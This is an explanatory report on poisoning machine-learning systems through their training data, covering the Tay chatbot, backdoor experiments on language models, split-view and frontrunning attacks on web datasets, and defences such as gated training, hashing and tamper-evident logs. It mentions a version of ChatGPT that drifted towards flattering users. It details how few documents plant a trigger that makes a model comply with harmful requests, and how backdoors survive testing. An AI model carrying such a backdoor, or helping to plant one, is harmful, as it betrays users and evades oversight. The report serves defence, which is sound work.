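# Controlled training and outside audits as protection against adversarial signals while a system is learning

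## How hostile signals corrupt a system that is still learning

In machine learning, a developer adjusts a program until its outputs fit a body of data, instead of writing out the rules it should follow. Spam filters, fraud detectors, recommendation systems and chatbots are all built this way. The method is useful where nobody could write the rules down, but it lets anyone who can influence the data influence the system. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of a system through its training data *data poisoning*. The first known case dates from 2006, when researchers used it against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

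### What training does

Training adjusts a set of numbers, the model's *parameters*. At each step the training program takes an example, computes the model's output, compares it with the answer attached to the example (the *label*) and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In symbols:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; x, y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the input, y for the label, L for the error measure, ∇L for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η for the step size. The rule does not depend on who supplied x and y or on whether y is true, so a forged label changes the parameters by the same rule as a correct one.

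Developers often use *reinforcement learning* when there is no correct answer for the system to copy. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone who controls the scores therefore controls how the system learns to behave.

A forged example changes a system more when the system has little honest data on the same point. Suppose a simple spam filter records, for each word, what share of the messages containing it are spam. A common word appears in 10,000 messages, 1,000 of them spam, so its score is 10 percent. Twenty forged spam messages containing that word raise its score to 10.2 percent. If a small firm's name appears in only five messages, all legitimate, twenty forgeries containing the name raise its score from zero to 80 percent. An attacker's share of the whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to their influence,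 and experimenters have changed the behaviour of large language models with a few hundred documents.

Here, a *learner* is a system whose behaviour is still changing in response to training signals. Its *learning phase* is any period when training signals can change its behaviour, including after release. A *training signal* is anything that updates the learner, such as an example, label, reward, rating or stored memory. An *adversarial signal* is a training signal that someone supplies or alters to make the learner behave as they want.

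### Why an attack during learning lasts

Attackers can also target a system that has finished learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the most common form evasion. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by marking a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit. This doesn't change the model, so it still reads unaltered signs correctly, and the attacker has to alter each sign they want it to misread.

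Poisoning changes the parameters, so the fault affects every user, even after the attacker has gone, until the developer retrains the system or returns to an earlier saved version (a *rollback*). More training on clean data does not reliably remove the fault. Researchers have designed backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off) to survive later retraining of part of a network. In a February 2026 account of its work on detecting backdoors, Microsoft cited experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove them.

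An attack can persist without changing a model's parameters. Some AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, keep notes from one session to the next. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques from the American research non-profit MITRE, covers attackers who persistently change an agent's behaviour by getting it to store instructions in its memory. This report therefore counts stored memories as training signals. Similarly, *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, says that collections of documents a chatbot consults before answering need the same protection as training data because they control behaviour in the same way.

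### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues divide the poisoning of training data by its aim.

- **General degradation** makes the system worse for everybody. In 2008 researchers fed a spam filter training messages that were marked as spam but full of words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages.
- **A chosen error** makes the system wrong about particular cases. Attackers sent many near-copies of one family of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would misclassify that family.
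- **A backdoor** is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger or condition is present. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had picked.

Some of these aims are much easier for a developer to notice than others. General degradation shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already watch. A chosen error shows up only if the test set contains the chosen cases, though there can be many of them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* gives the example of manipulated records that bias predictions of reoffending for one demographic group. Testing reveals a backdoor only if the tester tries the trigger or something close to it, and Microsoft notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. Developers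 can't find the backdoor by reading code either, because the behaviour is spread through parameters that people can't interpret by looking at them.

Terminology varies between sources. OWASP calls general degradation "sabotage" and treats "targeted" poisoning and backdoors as the same thing, while Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two. An auditor's statement that there was no targeted poisoning is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor defines the term.

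### The routes in

Attackers can corrupt training data in several ways without breaking into a system. Developers of large language models gather text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Some datasets store links instead of the material itself. OWASP cites LAION-400M, which stores the web addresses of images, so whoever later controls an address can change what a developer downloads from it. A seller can also make a recommendation system promote their products by posting glowing reviews from fake accounts.

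Hostile signals can also come through people the developer trusts. A supplier may have altered a dataset before selling it, or someone else may have altered it at the supplier or in transit. Labellers, who often work for a third firm, can enter false answers without changing the examples. In reinforcement learning, attackers can also target the program that computes the rewards. OWASP includes reward functions and collections of human feedback among the items that developers should keep under version control, with restricted access. An insider with legitimate access to any of these data or programs can do most of what an intruder could.

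Many developers download a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it. If the original trainer poisoned the model, searching the developer's own data won't reveal the problem, because the developer never handled the poisoned data. MITRE describes a poisoned model whose users were at risk of receiving and spreading misinformation. Defending against this depends on *provenance*, the record of where a piece of data (or, by extension, a model) came from and who has changed it.

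Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. Their documented cases are VirusTotal, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and Google's Gmail spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain by sending it millions of emails. In all three, the operator was continuously updating the system from material that outsiders sent in, which gave the attackers that control. The list probably leans towards attacks that were easy to notice, since a backdoor that worked would have gone undetected.

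### The case of Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says that Microsoft's engineers had trained the bot on anonymised public data and on lines by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language from the people it talked to. Within 16 hours it had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended the account.

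The company's explanation changed over the next two days. On March 24, it called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). In a second statement, reported in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), it blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills". On March 25 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised. The BBC's *Tay* quotes him describing a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Lee wrote that the attack had exploited a vulnerability, but he did not say what it was.

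Some of Tay's insults involved no learning. Walker (2016) reported at the time that anyone who told Tay to "repeat after me" got their own words back. According to *Poor Software QA (Process) is Root Cause* (2016), an outside analysis, the Twitter user @daviottenheimer found evidence in tweets and replies that people were exploiting this. Such a tweet shows only that the bot obeyed a command. This is an attack on a finished system, and the user has to repeat the command for every new insult.

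Tay wrote other tweets without being told to repeat a user's words. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". A report carried by Zeus News lists two remarks about Caitlyn Jenner, one admiring and one hostile, and notes that nobody had asked the bot to repeat either. IEEE Spectrum takes such replies as proof that Tay had absorbed what its attackers taught it, and Vassilev and colleagues also treat the case as poisoning.

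That may well be right, but the published evidence does not establish it. An offensive reply that nobody dictated could have come from messages the bot learned from after its release, from the data Microsoft used beforehand, or from stored conversations whose phrases the software reused without any change to the model. *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (New America, 2019) points out that Microsoft described the earlier data only as "public data". To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the saved versions of the model from before and after release, or a log of what went into each update, and neither appears to be public. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the MITRE record of the case, adds the possibility that attackers used the "repeat after me" function to skew Tay's dataset. If Microsoft was feeding those exchanges back into training, every dictated insult also became a training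 example, but only Microsoft could say whether it was. It is also not publicly settled whether the repeating was built in or learned.

If Tay was mostly repeating users, removing one command would have fixed most of the problem. If it was mostly learning from them, the command mattered little, and Microsoft needed to roll the model back and check what it let into training. Tay is good evidence that a crowd will try to corrupt a bot that learns in public, but rather weak evidence of how much a crowd can change a model in 16 hours.

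### Hostile, mistaken and dissenting signals

Much of the abuse sent to Tay was almost certainly deliberate. The evidence for this came from outside the training signals, in a post on the message board 4chan that linked to the account and urged readers to flood it with racist and misogynistic language.

Suppose a labeller working on data for a system that removes hate speech marks an ugly joke as harmless. The labeller may want such jokes to get through, may have clicked the wrong button, or may have honestly judged the joke to be satire. The dataset contains the same text and label in each case, so an auditor who has only the dataset cannot tell which it was.

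Mistakes, honest disagreement and hostile signals need to be told apart because they call for conflicting responses. A mistake calls for a correction, and perhaps clearer instructions to labellers. Honest disagreement is information, and a system trained without it reproduces the majority's judgement and is overconfident about it. A hostile signal should be removed, and everything else from the same source should be checked. OWASP excludes accidental falsehoods from the scope of security, which is a reasonable division of labour, but a system still learns from them as it does from deliberate ones. Even sincere approval can do damage, as in 2025, when users' ratings helped push a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT towards flattery with no attacker involved.

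An auditor also cannot rely on looking for wrong labels. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, so every label may be correct. The attacker does harm through the choice of examples or their fine details. Vassilev and colleagues also report that, without some added assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

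Auditors therefore work with two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of hostile cases that an audit flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose 100 of a million examples are hostile, and an audit has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 90 hostile examples and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct. The harmless examples it flags tend to be legitimate but unusual, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that discarding them reduces the quality and diversity of the data. Checking where examples came from helps more than reading their text more closely. For example, forty identical ratings from accounts opened on the same afternoon are suspicious together, even if no single rating is suspicious by itself.

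### Two safeguards, and the systems that cannot stand still

*Closed training* means training only on inputs that the developer has fixed, recorded and approved beforehand. It prevents live users, and anyone who edits a web page after the developer has copied it, from influencing the training. It does nothing about poisoned examples already in the approved set, and little about a dishonest insider. However, OWASP notes that a training environment kept separate from the rest of the organisation can have its own tests for poisoning that happened at a supplier or during data preparation.

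An *outside audit* is an examination of training inputs, records or models by people independent of those who did the training. After Tay, New America argued for opening training data to the public or to an outside organisation, but acknowledged that examiners might be able to identify individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Auditors need a fixed body of data to examine, which controlled training provides, and a developer's approval of its own data is more credible if someone with no stake in the result has checked it.

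Controlled training and outside audits are easiest to apply to a system that stops learning on release, but many systems have to keep learning. Spammers change their wording and malware authors rewrite their code. Such change, which makes a trained system less accurate over time, is called *drift*, and a filter that its operator never updates will gradually fail even if nobody attacks its training. *Open learning*, in which live signals update the system with no check in between, keeps up with drift but also lets hostile signals change the system. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on fresh sensor readings because a plant's normal readings shift as it runs. An attacker who imitates the readings of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to ignore them, so that the real attack later goes unnoticed.

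*Gated learning* is a compromise in which the operator holds back data collected in the field, checks it, and tests the updated system before it replaces the released one. This delays updates, and in the meantime the released system keeps missing whatever is new. The check is also hard to design because it has to let through gradual, plausible changes in the data, which are what a patient attacker will try to supply.

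## Deciding whether training must be closed to outside inputs

A product can have several training signals, and its developer has to choose between closed training, gated learning and open learning for each one. A chatbot may get its general knowledge from web pages, its manner from paid raters and its information about a user from that user's corrections. Different people can tamper with each signal, so a choice that suits one may be wrong for another.

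### The questions, in order

1. Who can write to the signal? The developer lists everyone who could add, change or remove an example, label, rating or stored memory, including suppliers and staff. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advise developers to ask whether the data comes from trusted users or whether anyone can supply it. The guidance treats a system as learning after release whenever data collected in operation affects its behaviour, and warns that this is not always obvious. A team that uses customers' conversations to prepare next year's version is running such a system, even if the released model never changes by itself.

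2. How much influence can one sender gain? The developer should count people and not accounts, since one person may own hundreds. Influence is greatest where honest data is thinnest, as with the small firm's name that twenty forged messages pushed to a spam score of 80 percent. It is least where learning stays on the user's own device, because a hostile user then changes only one copy of the model.

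3. How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it? A rollback restores the model, but it does not recover the money a customer sent to a fraudster while the filter was faulty. What counts is the harm that could happen before anyone notices the fault, and with a backdoor that may take a long time.

4. Would a bad update show before it acts? Ordinary tests often miss backdoors and narrowly chosen errors. Releasing an update to a small group of users first helps if the fault is frequent and mild, but not if it is rare and catastrophic.

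5. Can anyone inspect the inputs? There may be too many to read, they may be private, or they may never leave users' devices. An operator who can't read the content may still be able to check who sent it and when.

6. How fast does the world change? Developers can measure this with old versions of their own system. They take a version saved six months ago, score it on each month's data since then, and see when its error passes the level that users will accept. The recent data needs correct labels from a source that attackers cannot write to, or the measurement is open to the same corruption as the training.

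### Matching the answers to a way of learning

Closed training is the right choice when a bad update could do severe, irreversible harm and the developer has no test likely to catch the update first. It is also right when outsiders' data adds little. If a system trained only on approved data performs as well as one that also learns from users, the developer has no reason to accept the extra risk.

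Gated learning suits systems that need data from the field, provided that the developer can check the data or the updated model well enough and the released model stays acceptable during the check. For example, a five-day check fits easily if a fixed model stays acceptable for thirty days. If the model stays acceptable for only six hours, the developer needs a faster check or some other protection against whatever is new.

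Open learning has the strictest conditions. A single sender must be unable to change the system much, or able to change only their own copy. Any harm must also be small and reversible, and the operator must notice trouble quickly. Rapid change in the world is not enough by itself to justify open learning.

When the harm is severe and the world changes too fast for any gate, none of the three ways of learning is safe. The developer should then give the system less to decide, for instance by having a person or a fixed rule approve its riskiest actions. Aviation regulators already limit what learned components may do. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would at first accept no machine-learning components at its two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, which are for parts whose failure would have the gravest effects. It set the limit lower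 still for components that learn from unlabelled data, because methods for checking them are less mature.

### How large a hostile share is too large

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Michael Kearns and Ming Li, 1993) proves a limit on how much corrupted data any learning method can withstand. If an adversary controls a share of e/(1 + e) or more of the training examples, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e.

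The core of the proof is a tie. Suppose that two possible rules, A and B, agree on every input except one kind, and that this kind makes up a share e of honest data. The learner has to work out which rule is true. The adversary controls a share β of the training set and spends all of it on the disputed kind of input, always with the wrong label. Honest examples of that kind then make up (1 − β)e of the training set, and forged ones make up β. The two are equal when

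(1 − β)e = β, which gives β = e/(1 + e)

At that point the training data looks the same whether A is true and the adversary is arguing for B, or B is true and the adversary is arguing for A. The learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it will err on a share e of all inputs. Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't help, because the proportions stay equal.

For a target error of 1 percent, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99 percent. In a training set of a million examples, the adversary needs about 9,901. The other 990,099 examples are honest, and 1 percent of them, also about 9,901, concern the disputed kind of input, so the adversary's examples cancel them out.

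This is a worst case. The adversary knows the true rule, the learning method and the mix of honest data, can submit any example, and has unlimited computing power. The learner must succeed whatever the mix of inputs, with no information about who sent each example. Few real attackers have all these advantages, and many systems would tolerate a larger share of clumsy forgeries.

The developer can address the last assumption by collecting examples of the disputed kind from a source the adversary can't reach. A few hundred of these would break the tie, even if a million examples of unknown origin could not. This is a reason to record where each example came from.

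Kearns and Li showed that no guarantee is possible above the limit, but this doesn't mean that a system below it is safe. For backdoors, being below the limit is almost no reassurance.

### Why a low average error does not rule out a backdoor

In Kearns and Li's result, error means the share of ordinary inputs that the system gets wrong. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one ordinary input in a billion, a model that fails every time the trigger appears has an average error at most one billionth higher than it would without the backdoor. The model can therefore meet a 1 percent error target and still do whatever the attacker wants when the attacker supplies the trigger.

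Planting such a behaviour can also take very few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used a standard ratio of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They ran each set-up three times and trained 72 models in all.

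The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Poisoning the largest model at the 0.1 percent rate used in one earlier experiment would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

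The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard tests were close to those of a model trained on clean data.

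These experiments leave several questions open. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen partly because it is easy to measure, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a complicated action might need more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training afterwards. In a separate experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The number 250 is not a general threshold, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 in the main experiment and other behaviours may need different numbers.

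Even so, the result means a developer should judge a sender's influence by how many documents, ratings or labels one determined person could place, rather than by the share of the data that comes from strangers. In a set of 150 million documents, a share of just 0.01 percent is 15,000 documents. If a system learns from the open web, one person could almost certainly place hundreds or more.

### What official rules require

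British guidance from the NCSC advises organisations to decide whether learning after release suits their system and, if they allow it, to treat every retrained model as a new model. Even without an attack, retraining can change a model's answers in unfamiliar cases and make it lose correct behaviour. Organisations may therefore need to test an update as rigorously as the first release, and they should record what went into it and be able to roll it back. The guidance has no legal force. It also does not specifically cover reinforcement learning, so it is less useful to a developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings.

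Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. It does not ban open learning, but a developer would find it hard to show that a high-risk system with no check on its inputs meets these requirements.

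The date Article 15 applies depends on the type of system. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases (EASA, 2026). The original text set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for systems built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not the 2024 version.

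Aviation is stricter. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers only offline learning, in which the model is "frozen" when the regulator approves it, so a system that learns in flight could not be approved under it. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications, which it presents as its response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency as saying that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Manufacturers would retrain offline and introduce each new version as a controlled, documented change, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device's planned changes in advance.

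The agency released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. The agency's announcement contains nothing about online learning. A developer can complete reinforcement learning before approval, as with any other training, so adding it to the paper does not by itself allow a system to learn in flight.

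### Three systems worked through

The table gives likely answers for a camera system that helps an aircraft find the runway, an email provider's spam filter, and a chat assistant whose developer trains it on users' ratings.

| | Aircraft vision system | Spam filter | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write to the signal | Labelling staff, and anyone who can alter what the cameras see | Anyone who can send mail or open an account | Anyone with an account |
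| One sender's influence | High at quiet airfields | High for rare words and small firms | High on rare topics |
| Harm | Deaths | Misfiled mail, which users can recover, and fraud losses, which they often can't | Bad advice to many people at once |
| Would a bad update show first? | Not if the fault affects one runway | Broad faults would, narrow ones might not | Often not |
| Can anyone inspect the inputs? | Yes | Partly, since mail is private | Yes, but not the raters' motives |
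| Speed of change | Months or years | Hours or days | Slow for manner, fast for facts |
| Verdict | Closed training | Gated learning with a short delay | Gated learning with a long delay, and closed training for safety behaviour |

The case for closing training to outside inputs is clearest for the aircraft system. If it learned in service, somebody could paint markings near a quiet airfield that would strongly influence its training, because few landings there would supply other images. A fault confined to one runway would hardly change the average accuracy, so the first sign of it might be an accident. Waiting for a new version does little harm, since runways change slowly and airports announce building work in advance. If the manufacturer later adds recorded flights to the training set for a new version, it has to check them like any other field data, but the systems in aircraft already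 flying do not change.

A spam filter can't wait like that, but if it learned immediately from every "not spam" click, spammers could train it to accept their own messages. The provider can hold reports for a few hours, limit the weight of reports from new accounts, and test the updated filter on mail from users it trusts. In the meantime, fixed rules can block addresses that suddenly send a million messages. Open learning is reasonable where a user's clicks affect only that user's mailbox, because a spammer who marks spam as legitimate there doesn't harm anyone else.

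The chat assistant is the hardest of the three cases to decide. It needs constant learning less than it seems to, even though the world changes. Ratings mostly teach it manner and judgement, which can wait for weeks, and it can look up new facts without changing its parameters, although the documents it consults then need their own protection. The harm from a bad update reaches many people at once. OpenAI's checks did not stop the flattering version of ChatGPT from reaching the public in 2025, even though no attacker was trying to hide the fault.

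A developer should collect users' ratings in batches, limit how many each person can contribute, and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. Users' ratings should have no part in teaching the assistant which dangerous requests to refuse, because a hidden exception would do the most damage there. A large volume of honest data is also poor protection, as the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues show. Those experiments used written examples rather than ratings, so they do not show how many hostile ratings an attack would take. Paid and vetted raters can provide the ratings for training refusals in a closed setting.

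Other developers could answer the same questions differently. A hospital's spam filter might need a longer check if one blocked message could delay treatment. A chat assistant for a firm's forty employees could learn more freely, because the firm knows everyone who can write to it.

### The case against closing by default

Closing training to all outside inputs leaves the model fixed between versions, which creates security problems of its own. NCSC says that learning after release may be crucial to keeping a system secure as well as accurate, partly because it gives attackers a "moving target". Someone who finds a message that gets past a fixed filter can keep sending it until the next version is released. If approving that version takes six months, repairing a known fault may take six months too.

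The argument that regular changes help protect a model is sound for systems that face active opponents, though the guidance includes no measurement of how much protection they give. The argument is weaker when attackers supply part of the training data, because they can push the model towards the weakness they want. Gated learning keeps much of the benefit, because the model still changes regularly and attackers have less influence over the changes.

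Closed training can also create false confidence, because it doesn't remove poison already in the approved data. Souly and colleagues poisoned models through fixed datasets, without live users. The problem is greatest for large language models, because most of their data comes from strangers before the developer closes training.

Closing training to outside inputs can also make the system work less well. Data that a developer collects in advance often lacks the accents, lighting, slang or equipment that the system will meet in use, and the people whose circumstances are missing get the worst service. A developer who refuses all outside inputs keeps out some attackers but also loses corrections from these users, who know most about where the system fails. Delaying updates also costs money, and the amount depends on how quickly the system becomes outdated.

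These objections are good reasons to let a system learn from the field, but few justify letting it do so unchecked. For most systems that outsiders can influence, gated learning is the better starting point. A developer should move to closed training where the harm is irreversible and tests are unlikely to reveal it in time, and to open learning only after showing that a hostile sender could do little damage.

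## Building the controlled training environment

Closed training and gated learning need much of the same equipment. In both, the developer must be able to name every input that went into a model and show that nobody changed it between approval and training. Many of the steps below follow guidance on AI data security that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand.

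### Listing what can change the model

The list has to cover everything that affects the model's parameters, not only the files labelled as training data. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, includes outside vendors, open sources and synthetic data among a developer's sources. The list also needs to include the model that training starts from, the programs that clean the data or compute rewards, the settings, and the software libraries that the training code loads.

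People forget inputs, so the developer should test the list. One way is to copy only the listed items to a machine with no network connection and start training there. If the run stops because a file is missing or a program can't reach a web address, the list was incomplete. This test can't detect earlier changes to the files, such as a contractor's script that rewrote half the examples, so someone also has to trace each file back to its origin and record who could have altered it on the way.

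### Freezing each dataset

The developer then makes a private copy of each dataset, keeps it unchanged, and records its *cryptographic hash* so they can check later that the copy is still the same. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used standard, the string has 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Changing one letter in a million-page file also gives a string that looks nothing like the old one. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so two different files will not produce the same one by accident, and nobody has published a practical way to make them do so on purpose.

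For a dataset of many files, the developer hashes each file, writes the hashes in a list, and hashes the list. This final hash identifies the whole dataset, and if a later check fails, the list shows which file changed. The training program should repeat the calculation at the start of every run and stop if the result differs. For databases protected by a security certificate, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly advise developers to abort training and audit the whole database if the certificate check fails.

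The developer has to store the hash where people who can edit the data cannot change it. Otherwise an attacker can change the data, compute a new hash and replace the old one. Even a safely stored hash proves only that the data has stayed the same since the hash was computed.

### Two attacks on data that nobody froze

Many public image datasets, such as LAION-400M, store web addresses and captions instead of the images, so a team may download the images years after the curator made the list. By then some of the domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy one and choose what appears at its addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack *split-view poisoning* because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address.

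Buying expired domains was a cheap way to gain control of images in a training dataset. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, 0.71 percent of the images were on expired domains. A buyer with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.05 percent of the dataset, or about 200,000 images. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01 percent, about 41,000 images, cost less than $60 a year. Older lists were more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, someone could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for under $1,000.

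The researchers bought several domains for each dataset and counted the visitors, without serving any altered images. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether so few images would matter, they trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60 percent of trials. A second attack, intended to make a safety filter treat a chosen image as obscene, succeeded in more than 90 percent of trials. The captions stayed the same, so the attacker needed images whose captions already suited the purpose. The researchers allowed $1,000 for buying them.

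Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain had both changed hands and begun to serve different images, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements.

Their second attack, *frontrunning*, inserts false statements into Wikipedia articles just before Wikipedia copies them. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. A false statement that is on a page when the copying program reaches it stays in that copy, even if a volunteer deletes it from the page a minute later. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular page. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned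 6.5 percent of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that account bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

### The defences, and who uses them

A curator can protect against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image, so that the downloading program can discard any image that doesn't match. The protection is complete for images that were clean when the curator hashed them, but the check also discards harmless images that websites have resized or recompressed, because those changes alter the hash too. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on the 3.3 million images of Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched, so enforcing the check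 would have discarded more than 60 percent of the available images. Some hash functions tolerate small changes, but attackers can design images to fool them. A developer who keeps a complete copy from the first download avoids losing images in later runs, if they have the storage and the legal right to keep them.

The collector can defend against frontrunning by copying pages in random order, which forces an attacker to keep a false edit in place for much longer. The collector can also hold the copy back while trusted editors repair it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the time for repairs from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught on English Wikipedia from 50 to 90 percent. False edits could still survive on rarely read pages, or if they look correct to a human reader.

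By the paper's 2024 revision, six of the datasets came with hashes of their images, and the most popular downloading tool had an option to check them. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. The researchers had also notified Wikipedia but did not report that it had changed its procedure. In May 2025 the Australian agency and its partners still advised collectors such as Wikipedia to randomise their copying or allow more time for review.

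A published hash protects data only if software checks it. Two older datasets of faces had included hashes for years, but of the six most popular downloading scripts for each, only one checked them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a similar flaw in four leading coding agents, which the firm AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. The agents requested an approved version of a plugin by its hash but never verified that the code they received was that version. A developer can test for this mistake by changing one character in one training file and confirming that the run does not start.

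### A log that shows tampering

Hashes identify the data, but someone investigating a fault a year later also needs to know which data went into which model. For each training run, the developer records the hashes of every dataset, the starting model, the code, the settings and the resulting model, along with the names of the people who approved the inputs.

An attacker who can edit the log can remove the evidence, so each entry should also include the hash of the entry before it:

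h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash of the nth entry. Suppose a log has forty entries and someone alters the twelfth. Its hash no longer matches the one stored in the thirteenth. The forger can correct the thirteenth, but that changes the thirteenth's hash too, so each later entry must also be corrected, up to the fortieth. If the developer regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the team, the forged log's final hash will differ from the one that person holds. Anyone with the outside copy can then detect the tampering, though not prevent it.

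The chain can't reveal that an entry was never written, so the machines should write the log automatically and not train without it. Data also changes legitimately, for example when someone crops an image or corrects a label. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise storing each changed item as a new entry, digitally signed by the person who made the change. That person creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

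For public datasets, Carlini and colleagues propose open logs, like those already used for website security certificates, so that everyone could confirm they had received the same dataset. A company with private data cannot publish its log as freely, and a log alone cannot prove to outsiders that a model was trained only on the logged data.

### People and permissions

Whoever adds data should not also approve it, and the software should enforce this, because a written policy won't stop someone using a stolen account. A contributor places new material in a holding area. A second person examines it and releases it to the approved store, which the training machines can read but not change. An attacker then has to get past two people instead of one, by deceiving them or taking over their accounts.

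Requiring a second person to approve new training data helps only if that person checks it. Nobody can read 50,000 examples in an afternoon, so the approver should see where the material came from, what has changed since the last version, and a random sample that the contributor did not choose. Changes to the programs that filter the data should also need a second person's approval, since someone who can weaken a filter can let harmful data through without permission to add it.

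Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on protecting advanced AI, suggests that a company may also want to limit who knows how its filter works. An attacker who can test material against the filter can keep adjusting the material until it passes. Outside auditors still need to see how the filter works, under a confidentiality agreement, because otherwise the secrecy will also hide the flaws of a filter that doesn't work.

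### Isolating the training machines

During a run, the training machines should have no connection to the internet and should accept files, including software, only from the approved store. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two malicious versions of a Microsoft package appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python software. They stole passwords and access keys for cloud services as soon as Python started. A training machine that used a previously approved copy, rather than automatically installing the newest version, would not have run the malicious code. Without a network connection, even an infected machine could not have sent the keys anywhere.

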